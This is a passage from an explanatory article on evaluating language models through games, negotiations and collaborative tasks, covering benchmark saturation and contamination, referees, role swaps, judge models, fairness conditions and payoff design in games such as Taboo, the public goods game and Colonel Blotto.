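# Evaluating Language Models by Having Them Interact: Task Design, Fair Protocols and Known Pitfalls

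## What it means to score models by their interaction

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. It is usually measured with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with a reference answer or test for each, and its score is the share it gets right. HumanEval, for instance, is a set of short programming problems, and OpenBookQA is a set of multiple-choice science questions. In evaluation by interaction, the evaluators put the model into a game, a negotiation or a shared piece of writing, usually with other language models, and score how it acts there. Such a test costs more to run than a list of questions and can go wrong in more ways. Evaluators use it anyway, partly because fixed question sets have defects and partly because a single answer cannot show some abilities.

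### Where fixed question sets run out

Benchmarks wear out. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when it no longer separates the best models reliably and their scores approach the highest level yet observed. For 60 text benchmarks they compared the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅, with the standard error (SE) of that gap:

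S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

An index S near 1 means that the gap is too small to distinguish from noise. Akhtar and colleagues class an index of 0.7 or more as high or very high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that level.

That count depends on a modelling choice. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, they compute the standard error as if a benchmark of n questions had only √n. For a benchmark of 10,000 questions with a best score of 95% and a fifth-best of 93%, the index is 0.70, just inside the saturated range. If all 10,000 questions counted, the two-point gap would be about six standard errors and the index would be practically zero. When they switched between the two conventions, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five bins, although their order hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92). The ranking by saturation is therefore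 more reliable than the "nearly half" figure. Hiding the test questions made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks hid them. Saturation can also be good news, if it means that models have mastered the task.

Contamination occurs when test questions enter a model's training data, so that its score reflects recall. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a simple probe of four open base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing past its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write out other questions from the same test with their answers, which is hard to explain without contamination. Over many such runs it reproduced 96% of HumanEval and 85% of OpenBookQA, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA.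 When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and it dropped from first of the four models to last. This correction is crude. It cuts ERNIE's HumanEval score from 100 to 3.66, which is surely not its real programming ability, while any leak that the probe missed still counts in its favour.

Interaction reduces both problems but does not eliminate them. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* stresses that a game gets harder as the opponent gets stronger, and Chalamalasetti, Götze and colleagues noted in *clembench* (2023) that evaluators can easily make new instances of an old game. But Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026) warn in *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* that a model can learn the regularities of a simulator or the habits of a predictable opponent, much as it can memorise answers.

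### What a single answer cannot show

A model can often guess the right diagnosis even when the patient's record lacks the finding that decides it. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that on MediQ, an existing medical test, a mid-sized model answered roughly 60–70% of cases correctly from the incomplete opening information alone. A correct answer is therefore poor evidence that the model asked for what it needed. The paper's own test withholds a known number of facts, lets the model request one per turn, and separately records whether the facts it gathered settle the answer and whether its answer is right. Models often stopped asking too early. In logic problems with two missing facts, they underestimated the number missing about four times as often as they overestimated it.

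*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) also found a gap between recognising an ambiguous question and asking about it. When asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous, most of the models flagged 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When told to answer the same questions, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so only about 5% of the time. Some of this contrast is an artefact, because many of the models also flagged clear questions as ambiguous and the answering prompt told them to answer directly. The rates are also out of date, since the models tested were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 and their contemporaries, but the distinction between recognising an ambiguity and acting on it still applies.

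Interaction can also determine whether a model can solve a task at all. In *Interactive Benchmarks*, Yue, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave six models 46 puzzles, each a short, odd story with a hidden explanation. No model solved any without asking questions. With 20 rounds of yes/no questions, the best model, Gemini-3-flash, solved 30.4%. The score of zero without questions is partly by design, because the researchers kept only puzzles that can't be solved from the story alone. Newer models have since replaced all six. In a mathematics version, a model could submit an intermediate step, learn that it was wrong and change approach. Independent attempts with a similar text budget scored roughly 20–50% lower. This gap seems to measure recovery from mistakes, but it somewhat overstates the benefit of interaction, because the checker had the reference solution and its replies gave the model information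 that the independent attempts never received.

### When a task counts as interaction

Xuan and colleagues set three conditions for interaction. The system must operate in a loop with something outside it, such as tools, an environment, users or other agents. What it encounters next must depend at least partly on what it did before. And that dependence must matter for the evaluation. Exchanging several messages is not enough to meet these conditions. In a scripted dialogue, for example, the evaluator writes the questions in advance, so the model's replies don't affect what it is asked next. Private reasoning doesn't count, however long, because nothing outside the model responds to it, and neither do tool calls that are only hidden computation. But one short tool call may count if its result changes what the model has to deal with next. An *interaction task* is therefore a task in which what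 a model sees next depends partly on what it and other participants did before. The third condition leaves the most room for dispute, because whether the dependence matters is determined by what the evaluator wants to claim.

The definition is based on a view of evaluation as a mapping, E: X → Y, from the evidence an evaluator admits (X) to a judgment (Y), such as a score, a ranking or a pass. For a fixed question set, X usually contains final answers, while for an interaction task it contains trajectories, the ordered records of what the participants saw, did and replied. When Xuan and colleagues mapped a selection of existing interactive benchmarks, however, they found that many record the whole trajectory but score only whether the model reached the goal. Such scoring gives the same result to a coding agent that passes the tests by isolating the fault and one that passes them with a brittle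 patch. Xuan and colleagues do not want every test to become interactive, though; if a claim is about completion, checking completion is enough.

### One episode, from rules to score

In the word game Taboo, one player describes a word without using it or a few related words, and the other player guesses it. In an example from *A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation* (Schlangen, Hakimov and colleagues, 2025), the word is "ugly", and the describer may not say "displeasing", "despicable" or "unattractive". An *episode* is one complete run of the game, from its rules to its final result. Each player has a *role*, with its own goal, information and permitted actions. The describer sees the word, while the guesser sees only the clues. Two different models can fill the roles, or one model can fill both in separate conversations.

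When models play, they never address each other directly. A *referee*, in this case a program, sends the describer the rules and the word. The describer gives a clue about something unpleasing to the eye that makes a bad impression. The referee checks that the clue has the required form and contains no forbidden word, then forwards it. The guesser guesses "eyesore". The referee reports that the guess was wrong, so the describer has to adapt. Its second clue explains that the word names a quality of a person or thing, not a nuisance. The guesser answers "ugly", and the episode ends.

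Chalamalasetti and colleagues award 100/n points for a word guessed at the nth attempt, and nothing if three attempts fail, so this episode earns 50. This score, the *payoff*, belongs to the pair and can hide who did what. In their 2023 runs, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 averaged 93.59 on completed episodes with one assignment of roles and 62.6 with the roles reversed. A *role swap*, which repeats an episode with the roles exchanged, exposes such differences.

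An output that contains no usable move is an *invalid move*. If the describer leaves out the label that must open every clue, for example, the parser (the code that extracts an action from the model's text) has nothing to pass on. Evaluators treat invalid moves in different ways. Chalamalasetti and colleagues prompt the model again, abort the episode if it keeps failing, and report the share of completed episodes separately from the quality of play. In the poker test by Yue and colleagues, the referee folds the model's hand if one retry fails, so a formatting error loses chips and looks like bad poker. The prompts, parser, tools and limits through which a model takes part form the *harness*, and every score measures the model together with its harness.

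In competition, a model's score also depends on who else is playing. Yue and colleagues had their six models play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against one another. Each round, both players choose to cooperate or defect. Each player's payoff is 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gains 3 and the other player loses 1. The six models form the *pool*, and a model's score is its average payoff per round over all its matches. If a model that always defects replaced a cooperative member of the pool, the other models' scores would probably change even though the models themselves had not. The same can happen to the output of a *rating model* such as Bradley-Terry, a statistical model that estimates a single strength for each participant from many results.

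### Three families and two ways of scoring

In poker, chess and the Prisoner's Dilemma, models compete under the same rules, and a score measures how a model fared against particular opponents. In Taboo, or when one model writes a text and another edits it, models work together in different roles. They depend on each other, and Chalamalasetti and colleagues acknowledge that their quality scores typically cannot separate one role's contribution from the other's. Some games combine competition and joint work. In Werewolf, which Kelly (2026) presents in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* as a test of social deduction, villagers work together to expose hidden werewolves, and a model has to do well as both truth-seeker and deceiver.

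The remaining family pairs the tested model with a *simulated user*, a language model prompted to play the human it serves. τ-bench is an established example. In *LHAW* (2026), an agent receives a long task with details missing and can ask the simulated user questions. A second language model labelled those questions. By its labels, GPT-5.2 asked needless ones in 38% of the trials that contained any question, while the Gemini models clarified too little in 31%. Such figures are hard to attribute to the tested model alone because, as Huang and colleagues point out, a failure may come from a bad question or from an uninformative reply. They therefore replaced the simulated user with an exact algorithm in several of their domains.

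In all three families, the score comes either from the rules or from a *judge model*, a language model that scores or judges what other models produced. To score by the rules, code counts guesses or chips, and anyone with the transcript gets the same number. This requires a goal that code can check. Code can't check whether an essay has been edited well, so the practical choice there is between human readers and a judge model.

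A model's score can depend on which model judges it. In one of Yue and colleagues' tasks, models started with a vague description of a web page and asked questions in order to rebuild it. Grok-4.1-fast scored 57.22 under one judge and 31.28 under another. Changing the judge also changed the model that wrote the initial description, so differences in marking may not explain the whole drop. The ranking of the four models compared stayed the same. A judge may also show *self-preference*, a tendency to score output from itself or its model family higher than its quality warrants. In the story puzzles, the judge also answers the player's questions during the episode, so a wrong answer misdirects the player's next question and distorts the final mark.

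### Origins, and what to ask of a study

The idea is older than language models. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed testing a machine by having an interrogator exchange typed messages with it and with a person, then try to tell which was which. TextWorld, a 2019 environment for text adventures, was still built on the assumption that researchers would train a specialist program for the game. Schlangen and colleagues recount that the approach spread once general models could take the rules of a game as a prompt. Several proposals appeared in 2023, including clembench and a paper by Li and colleagues that set out conditions for a fair interaction. Public arenas followed. Google and the data-science platform Kaggle opened Game Arena with chess in August 2025, and Kelly announced the addition of poker and Werewolf in February 2026.

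Whatever the game, a study should be fair, repeatable and representative of the use it stands in for. A fair study gives the models comparable roles and a harness that favours none of them. A repeatable one ranks the models in much the same order when it is run again with new instances and random choices. A tightly controlled simulator makes runs easier to repeat, but Xuan and colleagues caution that it may reward tricks that work only inside the simulator. They also caution that a model that does well with one judge or simulated user may fail with another that is just as plausible.

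## Fairness conditions, roles and payoffs in theory

To judge whether an interaction was fair, an evaluator needs a task description exact enough to compare with the record of what happened. *Beyond Static Datasets* (Li, Li and Liu, 2023) takes its description from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its framework, DeepEval, consists of a task definition, two conditions on how to run the task, a message-passing algorithm and two scoring formulas. Much of the framework holds up, but the definition does not fit one of the paper's four tasks, and in that task the payoff measures something other than the decision-making skill it was meant to compare.

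### The task as a game

Li and colleagues write a task as

R = ⟨P, H, Z, P_f, U⟩

P is the set of players, here the models under test. H is the set of possible histories, where a history is the sequence of actions so far. Histories form a tree with the empty history as its root. Each action adds a branch, and any opening part of a possible history is also a possible history. Z is the set of terminal histories, after which nobody can move. P_f gives the model that moves next after each non-terminal history. U contains one payoff function per player, which assigns a number to every terminal history.

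Idiom solitaire, one of their four tasks, fits this well. Two models take turns giving four-character Chinese idioms. Each idiom must start with the last character of the previous one, and neither model may repeat an idiom. The history is the chain so far, P_f alternates between the two models, and the episode ends when one model breaks a rule and the other wins. Each model sees all earlier moves before making its own, which game theorists call *perfect information*.

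Because the evaluator wants to assess a model and each payoff describes only a single episode, Li and colleagues define a separate quantity, the model's ability θ, and estimate it from the histories by averaging payoffs. Most of the framework's claims depend on this step, because an average payoff indicates a skill only if having more of that skill reliably raises the payoff.

The definition also has gaps. P_f always names a model, so the tree cannot represent chance events such as shuffling a deck or drawing roles at random. Each payoff function must give one fixed number for a given transcript. In code review and machine translation, the other two tasks that fit the tree, a judge model supplies that number, and a judge that scores the same transcript 8 on one run and 9 on the next does not meet this requirement.

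### Anonymity, synchrony and the message pool

The *fairness condition* requires that participants be anonymous and that the referee deliver their messages synchronously. Anonymity should stop a model from exploiting the known weaknesses of a particular opponent. Synchronous delivery should give every model the same chance to gather information before it decides. Li and colleagues implement both with a message pool that the referee manages.

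1. The referee sends the rules to every model, so that none starts out knowing less about the task than the others.
2. In each round, the referee collects a message from every model that the rules allow to speak, and puts it in the pool. It forwards nothing yet. A model that answers late therefore cannot react to one that answered early, and speed brings no advantage.
3. Once all the messages for the round are in, the referee selects for each model those that the rules allow it to see, and sends them under neutral IDs. The models have no other channel, so two of them cannot share information behind the backs of the rest.
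4. The referee checks whether the task is over and, if it is not, starts the next round. No model can simply declare the episode finished while it is ahead.
5. After the last round, the referee scores the models from the pool. All scores come from one complete record, and no model reports its own result.

The second step matters most in their *public goods game*. In each of five rounds, every player receives 10 coins and decides how many to invest in a common pot. The referee multiplies the pot by a fixed factor and divides it equally among all players, including those who invested nothing. If the referee passed on each investment as it arrived, the last of four players would know the other three investments before choosing. The pool prevents this, so all four players choose without knowing what the others invested.

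Holding messages back does not help in a game where only one model acts per round. In Four in a Row, for example, the first player can force a win. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Google DeepMind and Kaggle run their Game Arena, also cites Dark Hex, in which players try to connect two sides of a board without seeing the opponent's stones. The first mover won 61.6% of 2,424 games. The paper's remedy is to play each pairing twice from the same random seed (the number that fixes the shuffle or starting position), swapping the models' seats for the second game.

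Anonymity comes in degrees. A neutral ID hides a model's name but not its writing style, and whether names affect play at all can only be settled by experiment. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) went further in their own version of the public goods game and shuffled the IDs every round. An agent could see that somebody had contributed nothing in the previous round, but not which current participant it was. This prevents agents from holding a grudge against one player across rounds. But it also prevents players from building reputations, one of the usual ways groups sustain cooperation, so stronger anonymity changes the game as well as protecting it.

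All these protections also depend on the referee, and Li and colleagues used a language model for that role. If it forwards a message too early or ends an episode a round too soon, the interaction is no longer fair, and the score does not show it. *MINDGAMES* (2026), the report of a competition with 944 submitted agents, describes a deterministic program as the referee. A program is the better choice for passing messages and enforcing rules wherever the rules are exact enough to code.

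The two parts of Li and colleagues' fairness condition cover only a little of what can differ between runs. Xuan and colleagues ask evaluators to specify the starting states, the permitted actions, what each participant can observe, how its counterparts behave, when an episode stops, what is random, and what carries over or resets between episodes. Two studies can satisfy the fairness condition and still differ on all of these. A harness that suits one model's message format better than another's can also satisfy it.

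### "Until results converge"

The *stableness condition* requires the evaluator to repeat the task in independent runs until the results converge. Independent runs do not influence each other, so a model must not carry over its memory from one run to the next. Li and colleagues do not define convergence, but they ran each version of the public goods game ten times and took that to satisfy the condition.

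The running average of a model's results can look steady before there are enough runs to tell which of two models is better. After M runs, a new result v moves the average by (v − average)/(M + 1), so the curve flattens as M grows. A result 20 points above the average raises it by 1.8 points after ten runs, but by only 0.2 points after a hundred. The uncertainty shrinks more slowly, as σ/√M, where σ is the standard deviation of a single result. If σ = 20, the standard error of the average is 6.3 points after ten runs and 2 points after a hundred. For the difference between two models run separately, the standard errors are 8.9 and 2.8 points.

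A usable stopping rule has to specify the quantity being estimated, the precision required and a maximum budget. For instance, an evaluator could stop when the 95% interval for the difference between two models is narrower than five points, or after 500 episodes, calling the order unresolved if the episode limit comes first. Waiting for the ranking to stop changing does not work, because two equally good models may go on changing places indefinitely, and an evaluator who stops at a convenient moment will report a difference that does not exist. Plomecka and colleagues point out that a schedule in which every pair plays equally often has no built-in stopping criterion. Their own schedule plays a pair less often once a rating model estimates the pair's order with high confidence.

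Repetition also leaves systematic unfairness untouched. If one model always moves first, a thousand runs give a very precise estimate of the wrong comparison.

### Symmetric tasks, asymmetric tasks and role swap

In a *symmetric* task, all models have the same role, the same permitted actions and the same goal. The public goods game and idiom solitaire are both symmetric, although in the second somebody still has to go first, and Li and colleagues ran each pair in both orders. A model's score is its mean payoff over M episodes:

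θᵢ = (1/M) · Σⱼ vᵢⱼ

Here vᵢⱼ is the payoff of model i in episode j. Payoffs of 48, 52 and 56 in three episodes give a score of 52.

In an *asymmetric* task the roles differ, and so do the goals and permitted actions that come with them. Li and colleagues recommend a *writer-editor* scheme for work that produces text or code. One model writes, the other corrects or polishes, and the exchange can continue until the two agree. They then swap roles and repeat the task. In code review, the reviewer comments on the program's correctness, clarity and efficiency, and the programmer revises it. In translation, a proofreader returns an improved version of the translator's text. A judge model reads the exchange and gives each role its own mark from 1 to 10. Marks for writing and marks for editing are not comparable, so the second formula averages them separately:

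θᵢₗ = Σⱼ I(sᵢⱼ = l) · vᵢⱼ / Σⱼ I(sᵢⱼ = l)

The term sᵢⱼ is the role of model i in episode j, and the indicator I equals 1 when that role is l and 0 otherwise. The formula therefore gives the model's average payoff over the episodes in which it had role l.

An invented example shows what goes wrong without it. Model A writes in three episodes and model B in one:

| Episode | Writer and mark | Editor and mark |
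|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: 8 | B: 6 |
| 2 | A: 8 | B: 6 |
| 3 | A: 8 | B: 6 |
| 4 | B: 9 | A: 5 |

B scores higher than A both as writer (9 to 8) and as editor (6 to 5). A has the higher plain mean (7.25 to 6.75) only because it was the writer more often, and writers get higher marks.

Role swap removes that error but leaves another, which Li and colleagues do not discuss. When two models exchange roles, they also exchange partners: A writes for B as editor, and B writes for A. Suppose that the evaluator scores only the finished text, and that its quality is simply the writer's skill w plus the editor's skill e. The two episodes then produce w_A + e_B and w_B + e_A, and their difference is

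(w_A − w_B) − (e_A − e_B)

If A is one point better than B at both writing and editing, their scores are equal, because A's editing improves B's text by as much as A's writing improves its own. Scoring each role separately helps if the judge can tell the contributions apart. Li and colleagues' judge could hardly do so fully, because one criterion was whether the programmer had improved the code as the reviewer suggested, and a poor reviewer gives the programmer little to follow. The reviewer also ended the exchange by writing "over" once it was satisfied, so a lenient reviewer gave its partner fewer chances to revise.

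The comparison is cleaner if a third model, C, edits for both A and B, because e_C then appears in both results and the difference is w_A − w_B. In a pool where every pair works together, the difference between A's and B's averages gets closer to w_A − w_B but doesn't fully isolate it, because A's partners include B and B's include A. With only three or four models in the pool, that one partner accounts for a third or more of each average.

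### Where the definition breaks, and a repair

The public goods game does not have perfect information. P_f assigns the next move to a single model, but in this game all four choose at once. If the game tree put their choices in an arbitrary order, the second model would know what the first had invested, which the message pool exists to prevent. The definition of the task therefore contradicts the algorithm. The algorithm is sounder because in every round it takes a set of models that may send and a set that may receive, and either set can have several members.

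Hiding a choice can change which skill a game requires. In Colonel Blotto, one of the four games in *MINDGAMES*, two players each divide a fixed number of troops among three battlefields, and whoever sends more troops to a field wins it. Suppose both have 20 troops and the first openly places 7, 7 and 6. The second can reply with 0, 8 and 12 and take two fields. Every open placement has a winning reply: give up the field with the most enemy troops and send at least one more than the enemy to each of the others. With perfect information, the second player therefore needs only arithmetic. When both choose in secret, no placement beats every reply, so each player has to guess the opponent's habits and avoid having obvious ones.

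*MINDGAMES* has a formal model that can describe this. It reads

G = (N, S, s₁, A, O, Ω, I, T, R)

N is the number of players. Instead of a public history, the referee keeps an internal state from the set S, beginning at s₁, and no player sees it directly. The function I(s) gives the *set* of players who must act in state s. Each player i receives its own observation Ωᵢ(s), a text from the set O. A contains every text that a model could produce, and a smaller set for each player and state contains the admissible actions, so the model also says what an invalid move is. T takes the actions of all active players together and produces the next state, if necessary with an element of chance. R gives each player a reward at the end. The differences among the four games can be read from these parts:

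| Game | Who acts | What a player cannot see | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | Both players at once | The opponent's current placement | +1 for winning more rounds, −1 for losing, 0 for a tie |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | All three players at once | The others' current choices | +1 for the highest total, −1 for everyone else |
| Codenames | One player at a time | For the guesser, which words belong to which team | +1 for the winning team, −1 for the losing team |
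| Secret Mafia | Some roles at night, all survivors by day | For villagers, the other players' roles and the mafia's private messages | +1 for the winning side |

The public goods game now fits easily. I(s) contains all four players in every round, and the current round's choices are part of the state but not of any player's observation. Li and colleagues ran the game in two modes, which differ only in Ω. In the first, each player learned what it had received from the pot. That amount is the same for everyone, and a model that knows the multiplier and the number of players can calculate the total investment from it. In the second, all players saw a sorted list of the investments, which shows how unequal they were but not who made them.

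Private observations also require a different idea of fairness from that of Li and colleagues, who wanted every model to have an equal chance to collect information. In Codenames, one member of each team sees the secret key and the other does not, and a referee that gave them equal information would ruin the game. Such a task can be fair only across episodes, with each model playing each role equally often.

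### A payoff that ranks players by stinginess

A task can meet every condition so far and still measure the wrong thing. In one round of the public goods game, a player's payoff is

πᵢ = e − cᵢ + (α/N) · Σⱼ cⱼ

where e is the endowment (the amount each player starts the round with), cᵢ is the player's contribution, α is the multiplier and N is the number of players. The last term is the equal share of the pot. It is identical for everybody, so it cancels when one player's payoff is subtracted from another's:

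πᵢ − πₖ = cₖ − cᵢ

The gap between two players' payoffs is exactly the difference in what they held back. For example, if four players with 100 coins each contribute 200 coins in total and the multiplier is 1.2, the pot grows to 240 and each player receives 60 from it.

| Player | Contributes | Keeps | Receives | Ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 60 | 110 |
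| C | 50 | 50 | 60 | 110 |
| D | 0 | 100 | 60 | 160 |

This ranks players by how little they contribute. The multiplier α doesn't affect the ranking because it cancels out of the difference between players' payoffs. With α = 5, each coin A contributes returns 1.25 coins to A, so A maximizes its own payoff by contributing everything. A still finishes last, with 250 coins, while the others end with 300, 300 and 350.

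Playing more rounds does not help. In Li and colleagues' version, each player gets a fresh 10 coins per round, so after five rounds two players' totals differ by exactly the difference in their total investments. The same is true of averages over repeated episodes. An evaluator could produce the same ranking by counting the coins each model kept, without computing the pot. Li and colleagues, however, interpret higher payoffs as better decision-making in complex scenarios.

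That reading can be defended. With four players and a multiplier of 1.2, an invested coin returns only 0.3 to its owner, a loss of 0.7. In a single round, a player who cares only about its own coins should therefore invest nothing. If every player reasons this way, the result is a *Nash equilibrium*, a situation in which no player can gain by changing its choice alone. Under these assumptions, stinginess is the correct decision, and the ranking rewards it.

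Over several rounds, a decision that earns a player less can still give it a better score relative to the others, because the other players may respond to it. Suppose that three players invest all 10 coins each round as long as everyone else does, and stop for good once somebody doesn't. If the fourth player also invests everything in all five rounds, each player earns 12 coins a round and ends with 60. If the fourth keeps its coins in the first round, it earns 19 while the others earn 9, and everyone keeps their 10 coins in each of the remaining four rounds. The fourth player then ends with 59 coins, one fewer than if it had cooperated throughout, but ten more than each of the others. It could earn more than 60 by cooperating until the last round and then keeping its coins.

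The models were told that their goal was "to have the most coins at the end of the game", which could mean having as many coins as possible or having more coins than anyone else. In the example, the first reading favours the 60 and the second favours the 59.

Comparing whole groups reverses the ranking. If every player in a group is a copy of the same model, the group's mean payoff is

e + (α − 1) · c̄

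where c̄ is the mean contribution. Since α is greater than 1, the more generous group earns more. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran the game this way, with seven copies of one model and 15 rounds. Each agent had 20 tokens to contribute, the multiplier was 1.6, and agents could join an institution whose members received another 20 tokens for rewarding or punishing one another. Full cooperation there yields 52 tokens per agent and round, and universal free-riding yields 40. They treated contribution as the success. Agents running Llama-3.3-70B gave 18.71 of their 20 tokens on average, while agents running o1-mini, an early reasoning model, gave 5.39.

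Even in groups of copies of one model, payoff is an imperfect measure of generosity once the agents can punish. A punishment costs the punisher one token and its target three, so the group loses four. The GPT-4o groups contributed 13.71 tokens on average, less than the Llama groups, but earned slightly more per round (48.07 against 46.83). That difference in earnings is well within the reported variation.

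Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?*, scored the game in the opposite direction. They also had copies of one model play together, in groups of ten, but they treated the equilibrium as the right answer. A model scores higher the closer its contributions come to zero, according to *LASP* (2024), a survey of language models in planning. Gemini-1.5-Pro scored a perfect 100 and one version of GPT-3.5 scored 38.9. Huang, Li and colleagues noted that GPT-3.5 cooperated spontaneously, which benefited the group but lowered the model's score. By their measure, the o1-mini agents, which contributed little, would have done well and the Llama agents badly.

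Neither direction is a mistake in itself. A model's ability to work out the equilibrium is separate from its tendency to cooperate, and the same behaviour can score well on one and badly on the other. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately gave their agents no goal, so a low contribution in their experiment shows a tendency rather than a failure to follow instructions. When agents are given an explicit goal, a low contribution can be evidence of ability.

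The reward in the *MINDGAMES* version of the Prisoner's Dilemma creates a similar problem. Each player's total depends on cooperation, but at the end only the player with the highest total receives +1, and all others receive −1. Totals of 31, 30 and 30 therefore bring the same rewards as 5, 4 and 4. If all three players tie, they all win, so players can still win by cooperating, but one successful betrayal is enough to win alone. An evaluator can find such problems before paying for any model calls. A few lines of code can play simple fixed strategies against one another, such as always giving, never giving and giving as long as others do, and show which ranks first under the scoring rule.

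### Choosing a task

*MINDGAMES* selects its games by information structure (who can see what) and incentive alignment (whether the players want the same result), which both determine what a score can show.

To test planning without guesswork affecting the result, an evaluator can use a game with perfect information, such as chess. Some of these games, however, can't separate models as they approach perfect play. With perfect play, checkers ends in a draw and the first player wins Four in a Row, so two games of Four in a Row with seats swapped give each model one win. Testing inference or bluffing requires a game with hidden information, such as poker, where the evaluator must also control for chance. Plomecka and colleagues have the models play duplicated hands, so that neither gains from better cards.

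The players' incentives determine which payoffs an evaluator can compare. In a game like chess, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the natural comparison is between the two players' payoffs. When partners share one goal, they receive a single team payoff, so an evaluator can tell their contributions apart only by changing partners. In games with mixed motives, such as the public goods game or a negotiation, the evaluator needs at least each player's own payoff and the group's total.

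Plomecka and colleagues' bargaining game shows how a single score can hide the size of the payoffs. Two models divide books, hats and basketballs that they value differently, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The overall leaderboard counts each episode as a win, a draw or a loss. If the higher payoff counts as the win, a deal worth 9 to one model and 10 to the other is a loss for the first, while a failure to agree, which leaves both with zero, is a draw.

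The remaining criterion is the skills that a game demands. Plomecka and colleagues asked 15 AI researchers with a background or interest in games, none of them an author of the paper, to rate ten games from 0 (the skill plays no part) to 5 (it defines the game). The six dimensions are:

- search and planning, or looking several moves ahead;
- tactical and constraint reasoning, about immediate threats and legal moves;
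- spatial and topological reasoning, about the layout of the board;
- uncertainty and belief reasoning, about what a player cannot see;
- social and mental-state reasoning, about what others want, believe and will do;
- language and pragmatics, about what words mean and what a speaker intends by them.

The mean ratings, to one decimal place, were:

| Game | Planning | Tactical | Spatial | Belief | Social | Language |
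|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 4.9 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Checkers | 4.4 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Four in a Row | 4.5 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Dots and Boxes | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Lines of Action | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Dark Hex | 4.3 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| Poker | 2.9 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 4.9 | 4.1 | 0.8 |
| Bargaining | 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 1.1 |
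| Coin Game | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Word Association | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4.6 |

The table helps identify gaps and duplicates in the suite. Only Word Association, a relative of Codenames, makes serious demands on language, which is a gap in a suite meant to test language models. The five board games at the top of the table have nearly the same profile. Because the overall leaderboard weights every game equally, half of a model's rating comes from one cluster of skills. Plomecka and colleagues acknowledge that their weighting ignores such redundancy.

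The raters agreed fairly well overall, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.745 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement). They agreed much less on Dark Hex (0.34, four raters) and on the Coin Game (0.44, three raters), in which two teammates collect coins without being able to talk. The rows for these two games are rough guesses, but they are also the rows needed to tell whether the suite covers hidden information outside cards and negotiation.

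Plomecka and colleagues also use the ratings to give each model a skill profile. For each game, they calculate how far above or below even the model's expected results are against the other models, then multiply that margin by each of the game's six ratings. They average the results over games and rescale each dimension so that the weakest model in the pool gets 0 and the strongest gets 1. In an early release, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same overall rating, 247.0 and 243.3, but Opus 5 was stronger on planning, tactics and space, while Sol was stronger on belief, social reasoning and language, which would matter to someone choosing a model to negotiate.

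But such a profile does not measure each skill separately. A good result in chess raises a model's planning, tactical and spatial scores together, because chess has high ratings on all three. Every game in the suite that strongly demands one of these skills also demands at least a fair amount of the other two. If a model plays chess well through tactics alone, its planning score rises anyway. To separate planning from tactics, an evaluator would need games that differ only in how much planning they require, such as short-horizon and long-horizon versions of the same board game.

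## The first role-swap experiment, re-read

In 2023 Li and colleagues tested their framework on four models: OpenAI's GPT-4 and ChatGPT (a version of GPT-3.5), Anthropic's Claude 2 and Google's PaLM. They concluded that GPT-4 was the best overall and that ChatGPT stood out in tasks involving Chinese. The models are long obsolete, but the tables are still worth reading closely because the role swap favoured one model even though every pair swapped roles as planned.

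### Tasks and conclusions

All four models played the public goods game together, and each pair without PaLM played idiom solitaire from a set of 30 starting idioms. The code-review problems came from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. The translation tasks were German to English, English to French and English to Chinese. PaLM was excluded from idiom solitaire and translation because it handled only English. Li and colleagues do not name the model that judged code review and translation.

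In the public goods game, GPT-4 and Claude 2 earned more than ChatGPT and PaLM. GPT-4 came first when players learned only their own earnings, and Claude 2 came first when they saw the sorted investments. ChatGPT won the idiom game, followed by GPT-4 and then Claude 2. In code review, GPT-4 came first as both programmer and reviewer, ChatGPT and Claude 2 were about level, and PaLM came last. In translation into English and French, GPT-4 came first in both roles, while ChatGPT came first in both for translation into Chinese.

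The experiment established that the format is feasible, but its rankings are much less secure. One procedure covered games, programming and translation. MBPP's test set has 500 problems, according to *Dr. Boot* (2025), so the twelve combinations of programmer and reviewer come to about 6,000 dialogues, none of which needed a human rater.

The public goods ranking is weak evidence of skill, since the payoffs order the players by how few coins they invested. In the one game that Li and colleagues reproduce in full, GPT-4 invested 36 coins over the five rounds, ChatGPT and Claude 2 invested 39 each, and PaLM invested 42. GPT-4 therefore finished three coins ahead of two rivals and six ahead of PaLM, whatever the multiplier was. In the last round all four models invested all ten of their coins. GPT-4's stated reason was that it no longer needed a reserve. Investing in the last round is a mistake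 at any multiplier if the goal is to finish with more coins than the other players, but the ranking doesn't show this because all four models made the same mistake.

### A chain of two idioms

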